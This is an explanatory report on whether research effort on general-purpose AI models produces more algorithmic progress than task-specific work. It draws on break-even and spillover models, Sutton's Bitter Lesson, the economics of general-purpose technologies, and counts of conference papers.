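# How algorithmic progress depends on general-purpose versus task-specific AI research effort

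## What counts as general-purpose and task-specific research

Researchers design or train a task-specific artificial intelligence (AI) system for one task or one narrow domain, such as translating text, recognising objects in photographs or playing a board game. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a single trained model that people can apply to many different tasks. For most of the field's history researchers built a separate system for each task, but since about 2020 much of the effort has gone into general-purpose models.

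Research effort means the people, money and computing power for experiments that go into finding better methods. It is an open question whether that effort produces more progress when it goes into general-purpose models than into task-specific ones, and nobody seems to have measured the effect directly.

### Training, compute and algorithmic progress

Most modern AI systems learn from data, usually with a neural network, which consists of layers of connected units. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training for general-purpose models. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and takes weeks or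 months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Post-training then refines the model with methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and is rewarded for those that score well. Developers often run reinforcement learning in an "environment", a simulated task with automatic scoring, such as a programming problem with tests that the model's code has to pass.

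Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a standard way of scoring. They compare training runs by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) each run used. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025.

Compute, data and algorithms are the three inputs people track to explain progress in AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and that training datasets grow about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic improvements can't be counted the way chips and words of text can, so researchers measure them by the compute they save.

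Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows these trends, defines progress in AI software as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. The common name for this is algorithmic progress, although the name is a little misleading, since better data may account for much of it. The size of the saving gives a second quantity:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

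Suppose a model needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some benchmark score, and a new method reaches the same score with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The new method halves the compute needed, so the efficiency gain is a factor of 2. A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP now has an effective compute of 2 × 10^24 FLOP relative to the old method.

This arithmetic assumes the gain is the same for small and large training runs, which may not be true. Researchers can check this with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data and training compute. Some methods save proportionally more compute as training compute grows. For these scale-dependent innovations, the claim "doubles effective compute" is meaningful only if the scale is stated.

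Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum, so Epoch AI also estimates a single capability score from many benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another measure, the returns to research effort, is the proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency relative to the proportional increase in cumulative research effort. With returns of 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency.

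### From separate systems to shared models

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) begins with the expert systems of the late 1960s to the late 1980s, for which engineers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Machine learning then let computers find the rules in data, but people still had to turn raw data into features a machine could use, and each model was tied to the setting its data came from. Dhar's example is a model that predicts pneumonia from one hospital's records and may not work at a neighboring hospital.

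Over the following decades, AI systems for different tasks came to share more of their components. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes this change in three steps. Machine learning allowed many applications to use the same learning algorithm. From about 2010, deep learning allowed them to use the same network design as well, and removed much of the work of designing features by hand. With foundation models, a term the paper introduced, many applications came to share the trained model itself. The paper places the turning point in language processing around 2019. Pre-training on unlabelled text had until then been one subfield among several, but afterwards nearly every leading language system was adapted from one of a few pre-trained models.

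Even then, each task needed its own fine-tuning data. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to remove that requirement in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, and gave it new tasks as text, with an instruction and usually 10 to 100 worked examples, without changing its weights. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 71.2%, matching or beating fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. It did poorly on several other benchmarks, including some for reading comprehension.

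Researchers were slow to recognize the change. In September 2021, more than a year after GPT-3, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running study based at Stanford University, still classed all state-of-the-art applications as narrow AI. Bommasani and colleagues had announced a paradigm shift only a month earlier. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because AI100 used "general" only for intelligence as flexible as a human's, a much higher standard than being adaptable to many tasks.

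Definitions of "AI model" have also changed. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records, kept 37 studies, and read more than 80 regulatory and policy documents. The definitions they found from 2016 to 2020 mostly describe statistical tools for particular tasks. Adaptable foundation models first appear in the definitions in 2021, and in 2024 the European Union's AI Act made "general-purpose AI model" a legal category. This is limited evidence for a history, and Sun and colleagues don't present it as a comprehensive one. It also dates a change in vocabulary, which could lag the change in research by years.

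The line between general-purpose and task-specific AI is still partly a matter of convention, so any count of "general-purpose research" depends on where it is drawn. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines set the threshold ten times lower, according to the law firm Freshfields, and the final guidelines exclude models that only transcribe speech or sharpen images, however much compute was used to train them. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to a range of problems in biology. It would be specialised under a definition that requires breadth across unrelated fields.

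### The system and the effort behind it

Research is also hard to classify because a system can be narrower or broader than the research behind it. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go, but AI100 pointed out that its methods were general. Later versions depended much less on Go-specific design.

The most consequential case is probably the Transformer, the network design used in most of today's general-purpose models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues developed it largely to improve translation, and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one position after another. The Transformer relates all positions to each other at once, through a mechanism called attention, so chips can do much more of the work in parallel. From English to German, the smaller of the two main models scored 27.3 on BLEU, a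 measure of overlap with human translations, after 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training. The best earlier single model had scored 26.0 with about six times as much compute. This is algorithmic progress as defined above, on one task. The efficiency gain differed even between language pairs. From English to French, the smaller model did worse than the earlier systems, and only the larger one beat them. Vaswani and colleagues also applied the design successfully to parsing English grammar, and within four years other researchers were applying similar designs to images, speech and protein sequences.

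"Attention Is All You Need" could be classified as task-specific research because its main experiments were on translation. But its consequences were about as general as those of any AI research, which someone classifying papers in 2017 could hardly have known.

A more recent example comes from mathematics. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, wanted a language model that was good at maths. They took a model already trained on code and continued its training on a mixture in which 56% of the text came from a purpose-built collection of mathematical web pages. That collection is about as task-specific as research output can be. But the project also produced a reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and a scoring function gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes

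$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. The older method it builds on trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer ought to be; GRPO uses the group's average instead and saves the cost of that network. With it, Shao and colleagues raised their model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

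The formula doesn't refer to mathematics, so the method can be used for any task with a usable score, and it spread as a result. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes the method's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes the method as widely used and uses it to train a language model for Go.

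Conversely, researchers who work on a general-purpose model may spend their days on one task. According to Epoch AI, developers have moved from raw web text towards heavily processed, often synthetic data that is strongly targeted at the tasks they want their models to do well. A team that builds reinforcement learning environments for spreadsheet work is doing task-specific research, even though the product is a general-purpose model. So companies' research may have shifted towards general-purpose work considerably less than their products have.

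### Three meanings of "lower barriers"

People who say that general-purpose research lowers the barriers to progress could have any of three claims in mind.

A general-purpose model reduces the work needed for each new task. Fine-tuning, as Brown and colleagues describe it, typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, while a prompt typically holds 10 to 100. Prompting saves this work when the model performs well enough, but the model has to be developed first, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It therefore becomes easier to add a task to an existing model but harder to train a competing one. Labelled examples and engineers' hours are not training compute, so adding tasks could take far less work while algorithmic progress, as people usually measure it, continued at the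 same rate.

Another claim is that a single finding helps many tasks at once. Bommasani and colleagues argue that when most language systems derive from a few foundation models, any improvement to those models can immediately benefit the whole field, though the derived systems also inherit any flaws. This claim is the most closely tied to algorithmic progress because, if it holds, the same research effort should produce efficiency gains on more tasks than it did when each task had its own system.

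The boldest claim is that models improve at tasks nobody worked on. The standard example is GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which Bommasani and colleagues say nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated. This would be a strong form of transfer, meaning improvement on one task that comes from training or research on another. The claim is also the hardest to establish, because a training set drawn from much of the web contains traces of many tasks. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, left open whether it learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

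### Rival explanations for fast progress

AI has improved very quickly since the shift began, but we can infer little about the shift from that alone, because other things grew over the same years.

Compute is the most obvious factor. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* reports that scaling compute has played a key role in AI development so far and projects that it will continue to do so. At the growth rate given above, training compute increases 25-fold in two years, which alone would have improved models a good deal. Newer systems also use more compute on each answer to write out long chains of intermediate steps, which raises benchmark scores without a larger training run. Research itself also requires compute, and Bengio and colleagues report that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending.

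More data is another candidate, but it is hard to separate from algorithmic progress. The amount of training text is a separate input, but Epoch AI counts improvements in its quality as efficiency gains. An expensive effort to collect better maths problems can therefore appear in the statistics as algorithmic progress.

The number of researchers has also grown. If many more people look for better methods, they will probably find more of them, even if each person is no more productive than they would have been in the era of separate systems. Crediting the shift to general-purpose systems would require evidence that the same amount of effort now yields more methods, and a rising total isn't enough to establish that.

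These explanations may not be fully independent of the shift either. A company can more easily justify a very large training run when the resulting model has many commercial uses, so the move to general-purpose models could have caused some of the growth in compute and in the hiring that goes with it.

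## Arguments from theory: when shared research beats separate research

Simple models can't settle whether general-purpose research produces more progress for the same effort, but they show which quantities the answer depends on.

### A break-even model

The numbers in this first model are invented for illustration. Suppose a separate system costs $F$ to develop for each task, so that $N$ tasks cost $NF$. A general-purpose model costs $G$ to develop once, plus an adaptation cost $a$ for each task, so that $N$ tasks cost $G + Na$. The general route is cheaper when

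$$N > \frac{G}{F - a}$$

With $F = 10$, $a = 1$ and $G = 450$, the break-even point is 50 tasks. For 20 tasks, separate systems take 200 units of effort and the general route takes 470. For 200 tasks, separate systems take 2,000 and the general route takes 650.

The break-even point depends heavily on the adaptation cost $a$. Raising $a$ from 1 to 5.5 doubles the break-even point to 100 tasks, and if $a$ is as large as $F$, the general route never beats separate research, however many tasks there are. The adaptation cost also probably varies from case to case. Economists call the work of fitting a broadly useful technology to a particular business co-invention, and *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* notes that research on adoption emphasizes how much the cost of this work varies between firms.

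The model also leaves out time. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, worked through a similar choice for computer chips, with time included. A buyer can get a specialised chip that is faster at one kind of calculation, or spend the same money on a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice when

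$$\frac{P_s}{P_u} \geq \frac{e^{rT} - 1}{rT}$$

Here $P_s/P_u$ is the specialised chip's initial speed advantage, and $r = \ln(1 + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the yearly improvement in general-purpose chips. $T$ is the number of years the buyer must keep the specialised chip for the two options to cost the same. $T$ falls as production rises, because the fixed cost of about $30 million is spread over more chips.

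The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004. At that rate, a specialised chip that was ten times faster was worth making only in a production run of at least about 167,000. From 2008 to 2013 the improvement was only 8% a year, and a run of 27,000 was enough. For a specialised chip that was twice as fast, the minimum run fell from about 1,000,000 to 81,000.

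If the same logic holds for AI models, a specialised system can be the best available at release and still be a poor investment, because the next general-purpose model overtakes it. If general-purpose models improve more slowly, specialisation becomes attractive again. The analogy is loose because developers can often rebuild a specialised AI system on top of a newer general-purpose model, which is impossible with a chip.

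### When findings spill over

Progress on each task depends on how much of each unit of research effort is useful for that task. Research can cover many tasks with few resources without making faster progress on them.

Suppose a field has 100 units of effort and 20 tasks. If researchers spread the effort evenly over separate systems, and nothing they learn on one task helps with another, each task gets 5 units. If they put all 100 units into a shared model, and a fraction $s$ of that work is useful for each task, each task gets $100s$ units. Shared research wins when

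$$s > \frac{1}{N}$$

which here means that more than 5% of it has to be useful to each task. With 200 tasks, 0.5% is enough. This threshold holds whatever the returns to research effort are, as long as more useful effort means more progress. The returns do affect the size of the advantage. If they diminish quickly, a task with 10 units of useful effort may do only slightly better than a task with 5.

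The threshold is very low partly because the model is biased against separate research. It assumes that task-specific work never helps other tasks, but the Transformer, which came out of translation research, is a counterexample. It also assumes that separate research divides effort evenly among tasks. A commercially valuable task might instead receive 40% of all effort, and it would then gain from sharing only if more than 40% of the shared work was useful to it.

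The fraction of shared research that is useful also differs between tasks. Suppose it is 20% for 15 of the tasks and 1% for the other five. Sharing then changes the useful effort on each task from 5 units to 20 for the 15, and to 1 for the five. The total rises from 100 to 305, so an average over all 20 tasks would probably show a large gain even though a quarter of them would be worse off.

Tasks with little data may lose out when research is shared. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, point out that advertising and media have abundant data for training neural networks, while education has much less. But scarce data hurts separate research too. GPT-3 could learn some tasks from 10 to 100 examples, so some tasks with little data may be among those that gain most from shared research. The tasks most at risk are those for which specialists would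 have found another way around the shortage, for example by writing rules or building a simulator.

Tasks without clear feedback are a harder case because they are hard to score for reinforcement learning. The effects of a lesson plan, for example, can take years to appear. For the same reason, these tasks rarely have good benchmarks, so any harm to them would tend not to show up in statistics on AI progress.

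*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) proposed modelling such relationships between tasks several years before the shift to general-purpose models. At the time, people commonly said that AI's subfields were advancing quickly while systems that combined several abilities lagged behind. Brundage borrowed an idea from psychologists, who had explained the correlation between human cognitive abilities by supposing that the abilities strengthen each other. An AI version would also include negative interactions, where combining two abilities in one system makes it worse at either.

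Brundage gave no equations for this, but a simple version extends the spillover model:

$$u_i = \sum_j s_{ij} e_j$$

The useful effort on task $i$ is $u_i = \sum_j s_{ij} e_j$, where $e_j$ is the effort spent on task $j$ and $s_{ij}$ is the fraction of that effort that helps with task $i$. This fraction can be negative, and $s_{ij}$ need not equal $s_{ji}$. For example, research on mathematics could help programming a lot even if research on programming does little for mathematics. Separate research without spillovers is the special case in which $s_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.

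Brundage also wanted models of progress to count the human work needed in each new domain, which is the adaptation cost $a$ from the break-even model. On this view, a score represents more progress if a non-expert can get it than if a graduate student has to adapt the algorithm first. The example was DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play a wide range of Atari video games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game. The paper does not estimate how strongly the subfields affect each other. It suggests using publication and funding data to map where the effort goes, but such data can supply only the $e_j$ in the equation, and estimating the $s_{ij}$ requires evidence about transfer.

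### The Bitter Lesson

So far the useful fraction of shared research has been a number we can set as we like. The best-known argument that general methods are worth the effort comes from Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws four observations from 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge of a task into their systems.
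2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation, through search or learning.

Search here means trying out large numbers of possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves.

This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of it, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve results. Over a slightly longer period they get vastly more, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on built-in knowledge. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but each takes time from the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

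Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, and its programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

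A general method catches up with a specialized one sooner when computation grows faster. Suppose that built-in knowledge helps a system as much as a tenfold increase in computation would, but that this system gains nothing from extra computation. If performance per dollar improves by 48% a year, a general method with a fixed budget closes the gap in about six years. If it improves by 8% a year, closing the gap takes about 30 years.

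Training compute for the largest models has grown much faster than either rate, at about fivefold a year, which closes a tenfold gap in less than 18 months. But even at 48% a year, cheaper general-purpose chips would supply a factor of only about 1.5 of that yearly growth. The rest has to come from sources such as larger budgets and chips specialised for neural networks. So Sutton's mechanism has worked well in recent years, but largely for a reason other than the one Sutton gave. Spending also can't grow several-fold a year indefinitely.

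Another weakness is that search and learning won in all four examples. In each, either a program could generate its own experience or researchers could collect plenty of data with clear right answers. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks how many problems are similar enough to search and learning for the pattern to continue. A fair test would fix a list of problems in advance and count how often each approach won. It would also need a deadline, because "in the long run" lets a defender claim that any surviving hand-built method will eventually lose.

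The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes two later studies that looked for the pattern more systematically. One examined 20 years of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. The other found that general techniques for stabilising neural network training helped a family of reinforcement learning algorithms more than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning did. The second study is more informative because Sutton had already used vision as an example.

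The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that the supposedly general methods contain a lot of human design. The convolutional networks then used to label images have a built-in assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and learning this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also have to design the network for most problems, and collect and label the training data. Brooks calls this "sleight of hand" because the human work has moved elsewhere, and he argues that a fair comparison has to count everything a method requires, including this work.

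Brooks's example of convolution is weaker now that researchers have applied Transformers, which don't need it, to images. His point about total cost is stronger, because general methods will look more productive than they are if nobody counts the work that now goes into preparing data for particular tasks. Still, the break-even model suggests a partial answer to Brooks. Human work on a shared network design is a fixed cost that many tasks can share, whereas human knowledge built into a chess program helps only with chess.

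Sutton's conclusion also isn't enough to make the case for general-purpose models. The program that beat Kasparov used a general method, but it could only play chess. A field could follow Sutton's advice completely by training a separate network for every task with the same algorithm, which is roughly what AI researchers did for much of the 2010s. The case for using one model for many tasks depends on spillovers between the tasks, and Sutton's examples aren't evidence of those.

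### General-purpose technologies

Economists have studied similar questions for older inventions. In the 1990s Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed a theory of general-purpose technologies, such as the computer chip. Bresnahan defines them as technologies that are widely used, can keep improving, and enable innovation in the industries that use them. Because many users can reuse the same invention, its value to society grows faster than the number of its uses.

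In Thompson and Spanuth's account of chips, early buyers pay for improvements, the better product attracts buyers from more industries, and their money pays for the next round of improvements. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for calculator chips. Intel chose to make a general-purpose processor that could be programmed to work as a calculator, rather than a specialised design. By one estimate, processor performance has improved about 400,000-fold since that chip appeared in 1971.

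In theory, companies may invest too little in general-purpose technology, because the developer pays for the research while other companies get many of the benefits. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found signs of this in the history of the American farm tractor. Early tractors worked well for wheat but couldn't drive between rows of corn without destroying the crop. Manufacturers knew there was a large market for a tractor that could do both, but Ford had no program to develop one. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding theirs, and it continued only because the company's president gave it special funding. International Harvester released its general-purpose tractor in 1925, and competitors rushed to copy it. General-purpose designs went from a negligible share of production before then to more than 85% of tractors built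 from 1933 to 1940.

AI companies seem to have been less reluctant, perhaps partly because a company can sell access to the same model to customers in many industries, and so collect more of the benefits than a tractor maker could. The spread of customers across markets matters as well as their number. *Specializing in Generality* (Conti, Gambardella and Novelli, 2019) studied American laser manufacturers from 1993 to 2001, some of them in states where a new regulation had made it more expensive to move into finished products. The results fitted the paper's prediction that companies would respond by developing lasers with more applications, and selling them to other manufacturers, when potential buyers were spread fairly evenly over several markets. When most buyers are in one or two large markets, a technology made for those markets is likely to be more profitable. The break-even model leaves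 this out because it treats all tasks as equally valuable.

The cycle can also reverse. Thompson and Spanuth cite a universal electric motor that the Hamilton-Beach company sold in the early twentieth century. Households could attach it to different manual appliances, which was cheaper than buying a motor with each one. But motors didn't improve fast enough for a single design to suit both a small fan and a powerful blender, and manufacturers went back to separate motors. Thompson and Spanuth think the same is happening to chips. As general-purpose chips improve more slowly, heavy users switch to specialised ones, which leaves less money for improving general-purpose chips. Applications that don't warrant their own chip are left in a "slow lane", relying on the general-purpose ones.

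Deep learning was one of the main causes of the decline in shared hardware. Neural networks ran so much faster on graphics processors that companies began to design chips specifically for neural networks. Sharing in AI software increased over the same few years.

The main limitation of this theory for algorithmic progress is that it explains how much research money a technology attracts, but not how much progress each unit of research effort produces.

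### The case for exploration

The arguments for shared research assume that researchers have picked a good approach to share. If a better one exists, researchers who concentrate on the current favorite could take years longer to find it.

Klinger and colleagues, who measured the diversity of topics in AI papers, give three reasons to keep working on several approaches. If the dominant approach turns out to have a serious flaw, the field needs something to switch to. Some users, such as those with little data, may need a different kind of system. And new methods often combine ideas from separate traditions. Their example is AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with older techniques for searching through possible moves. Sutton also draws on the history of Go, but to argue for methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. The two readings are compatible, because researchers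 still had to keep developing both traditions until they could be combined.

An approach can also become dominant for reasons other than merit. Researchers had many of the key ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but lacked the hardware to use them at scale. The chips that made it practical in the 2010s came from the video game industry. Deep learning's success then attracted investment, data and skilled people, which made it harder to challenge. Klinger and colleagues, following Sara Hooker, call this a hardware lottery. Other good ideas may have been neglected because they did not suit the available hardware.

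Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, shows how the problem can arise even when everyone makes sensible choices. In the simplest version of the model, a scientist divides one unit of time between a technology in use today and an alternative that may replace it in the next period, with probability $p$. If the scientist spends $x$ on a technology, the chance of improving it is $h(x)$. Before the next period somebody else may improve the same technology further, with probability $v$, and the original scientist then earns nothing more from it. The time spent on today's technology, $x$, satisfies

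$$h'(x)\,[1 + (1-p)(1-v)] = h'(1-x)\,p(1-v)$$

The left side is the gain, including an immediate reward, from slightly more work on today's technology. The right side is the gain from slightly more work on the alternative, which the scientist receives only if the switch happens and nobody else has improved on the result. As $v$ approaches 1, the right side shrinks towards zero and the scientist spends all their time on today's technology. A planner who cared about total output would still put some work into the alternative, because later improvements build on earlier ones regardless of who profits.

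To see how large the difference can be, suppose that $h(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the chance of a switch is 50%, and each improvement is worth 20%. These values are illustrative and don't come from Acemoglu's paper. With $v = 0.5$, the scientist spends about 4% of their time on the alternative, while the planner would have them spend 11%. With $v = 0.9$, the figures are 0.2% and 12%. AI researchers often build on each other's published work within months, so the higher value of $v$ may fit them better, although many also work for citations or out of curiosity, not only for profit.

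Acemoglu's paper also contains much of the counterargument. Researchers who concentrate on the same approach can build on each other's results. Researchers also differ in their skills and beliefs, and the lack of diversity is partly corrected by those who are unusually optimistic about a neglected approach and work on it anyway, as some did with neural networks during their long period out of fashion. Hindsight is also misleading, because we remember the neglected ideas that later succeeded and forget most of the ones that deserved neglect. Even several cases in which more diversity would have helped therefore don't show that it was worth pursuing at the time.

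Another possible reply to the exploration argument is that researchers can still try many kinds of data, training methods and network designs within general-purpose models. Earlier research on separate systems wasn't especially diverse in its methods either, since many of those systems used deep learning by the mid-2010s. The exploration argument therefore counts against concentrating on any one method, and it counts against general-purpose models only indirectly, to the extent that a very expensive training run leaves less room for unproven ideas.

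How much exploration is worthwhile depends on odds that are very hard to estimate. Suppose the field moves 10% of its effort to alternatives and returns to research effort are 1, so the leading approach ends up 10% less efficient. If the alternatives have a 2% chance of producing a method ten times as efficient as the leading one, expected efficiency is 6% higher than without the move. If the chance is 1%, expected efficiency is 2% lower.

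## Publication and staffing records: how the shift is measured

The benefit of shared research and the concern that researchers explore too little both depend on where research effort goes. Nobody records that effort directly. Conference papers are the most complete public evidence of it, and companies' staff numbers and computing budgets reflect some of the work that never becomes a paper.

### Counting papers by keyword

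Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers accepted by five conferences from 2017 to 2025. Three of the conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) cover machine learning in general, CVPR covers computer vision, and ACL covers language processing. They identified each paper's topics with KeyBERT, which represents a text and its candidate phrases as lists of numbers and picks the phrases closest in meaning to the text. They ran it on each paper's title and any keywords its authors supplied. They also removed near-duplicate phrases and used a fixed vocabulary for each conference to merge variant names for the same topic.

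Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences were growing too, so the shares are more informative. These papers made up under 4% of 8,733 papers in 2022, 8% of 12,121 in 2023, and 19% of 19,800 in 2025. The count rose at least elevenfold in three years, partly because the conferences accepted a little more than twice as many papers overall.

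Reinforcement learning shows why this adjustment matters. The number of papers on it grew from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but their share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Khanbayov and Kurban contrast this smooth growth with the sudden rise of language models, which they call a phase transition.

By contrast, the number of ACL papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. ACL accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so translation's share fell by almost two-thirds. The number of papers on other narrow language tasks, such as correcting grammar or working out which person a pronoun refers to, also levelled off or declined.

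Some of this is probably researchers leaving single tasks for general-purpose models. But someone who used to write "neural machine translation" and now studies how well language models translate will seem to have changed topic while working on the same problem. The work under a label can also change. Khanbayov and Kurban suspect that reinforcement learning grew faster in 2024 and 2025 because researchers had started using it to train language models. If so, the steady 6% hides a move from task-specific systems to general-purpose ones.

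Paper counts also depend on how broadly a topic is defined. In the study's ranking of topics, "large language model" and "large language models" are listed separately, in first and second place. The plural label alone covers about 1,296 papers in 2025, or 6.5% of the total, compared with 19% for all keywords containing "language model" combined. Similarly, reinforcement learning has 1,202 papers when its subtopics are included, but only 595 under the single label.

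Past growth is a weak guide to what researchers will take up next. Khanbayov and Kurban flagged topics as about to surge if they were new, growing fast, present at several conferences and not yet large. Of 223 topics, 71 met these criteria as of 2022, and 19 of those had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 30 of all 223. Flagged topics were therefore about twice as likely as the average topic to grow that much, but nearly three-quarters of them did not.

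### Broader counts

A keyword finds only the papers that use it. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, instead gave a language model the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences, and asked it to decide which were about large language models. It picked out the following numbers:

| Year | Papers about language models |
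|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 |
| 2020 | 1,105 |
| 2021 | 1,595 |
| 2022 | 2,027 |
| 2023 | 3,854 |
| 2024 | 7,109 |

On this count the rise starts much earlier. The number quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, while the keyword count stayed below 340. Some of the difference comes from the larger set of conferences. Much of the rest probably comes from vocabulary. Xia and colleagues treat BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, as a large language model, but many people who worked with BERT wouldn't have used that phrase. So the 2023 jump in the keyword count partly reflects wider use of the term.

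The two studies differ even more on language processing. Xia and colleagues class more than 60% of 2024 papers at conferences such as ACL as language-model papers. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the label "large language models" covers only 10% of ACL papers in 2025. Both numbers could be accurate for what they measure, but either could be off by a factor of six as an estimate of the share of general-purpose research.

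Sorting by language model has its own errors. Xia and colleagues used a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights, and give no error rate for its decisions. About 152,000 papers did not make the list. If the model wrongly accepted even 1% of that number, around 1,500 of the 16,193 papers on the list would be mistakes. Such mistakes would distort the early years most, because there were few real language-model papers then.

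The larger problem for measuring the shift is that the list mixes research on general-purpose models with research that uses them for one purpose. At ASE, a software engineering conference, the papers are about writing, repairing and testing code. At ICRA, a robotics conference, some are about self-driving cars. Many of these papers have goals as narrow as those from the era of separate systems, even though it is reasonable to call them language-model papers.

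Both approaches also require someone to decide in advance what to look for. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its topics from 104,482 papers at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. A clustering program grouped papers with similar titles and abstracts into more than 300 topics, and a language model named them. By 2025, reasoning, handling long texts and training on people's preferences were each the topic of more than 200 papers a year, while the number on neural machine translation was flat or declining.

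That agrees with the keyword study, but the database has large gaps. It contains 264 papers from 2020 for a group of five machine learning conferences, although Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,665 at just three of them. For 2025 it has 18,145 papers from 22 conferences, fewer than the 19,800 that Khanbayov and Kurban found at five. Xue and colleagues measure a topic's growth from 2023 to 2025, and their total for 2023 was 20,944, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would appear to shrink by 7% a year. The decline of translation is probably real, since the keyword study found it too, but small declines in this dataset are weak evidence that a topic is shrinking.

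For the years before 2017, it is hard to decide which papers count as AI. Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022), in *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, searched titles and abstracts for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "data science", and found 257,000 papers from 1990 to February 2022. They mapped which topics appeared together, then measured how closely the topics within each theme were linked and how strongly the theme connected to the rest of the field. Expert systems scored low on both counts in all seven periods. Deep learning was a well-developed niche in 2010–14 and became central from 2015. This is a useful history of methods, but it doesn't directly measure the shift from task-specific to general-purpose research, because researchers used deep learning to build separate systems before they used it to build shared ones. The dataset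 also leaves out any paper, on translation for example, whose title and abstract contain none of the four phrases.

### Topic diversity

Counts of single topics can't show whether the field as a whole has narrowed. Klinger and colleagues tested this on AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020, using a program that infers topics from words that tend to occur together. One of their measures, balance, depends only on how evenly the papers are spread over topics. Another, Weitzman's, adds up how different the topics are, however few papers each has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two:

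$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is larger when they rarely appear in the same papers. If two topics split a field evenly, $D$ is 0.1 when the distance between them is 0.2, and 0.4 when it is 0.8.

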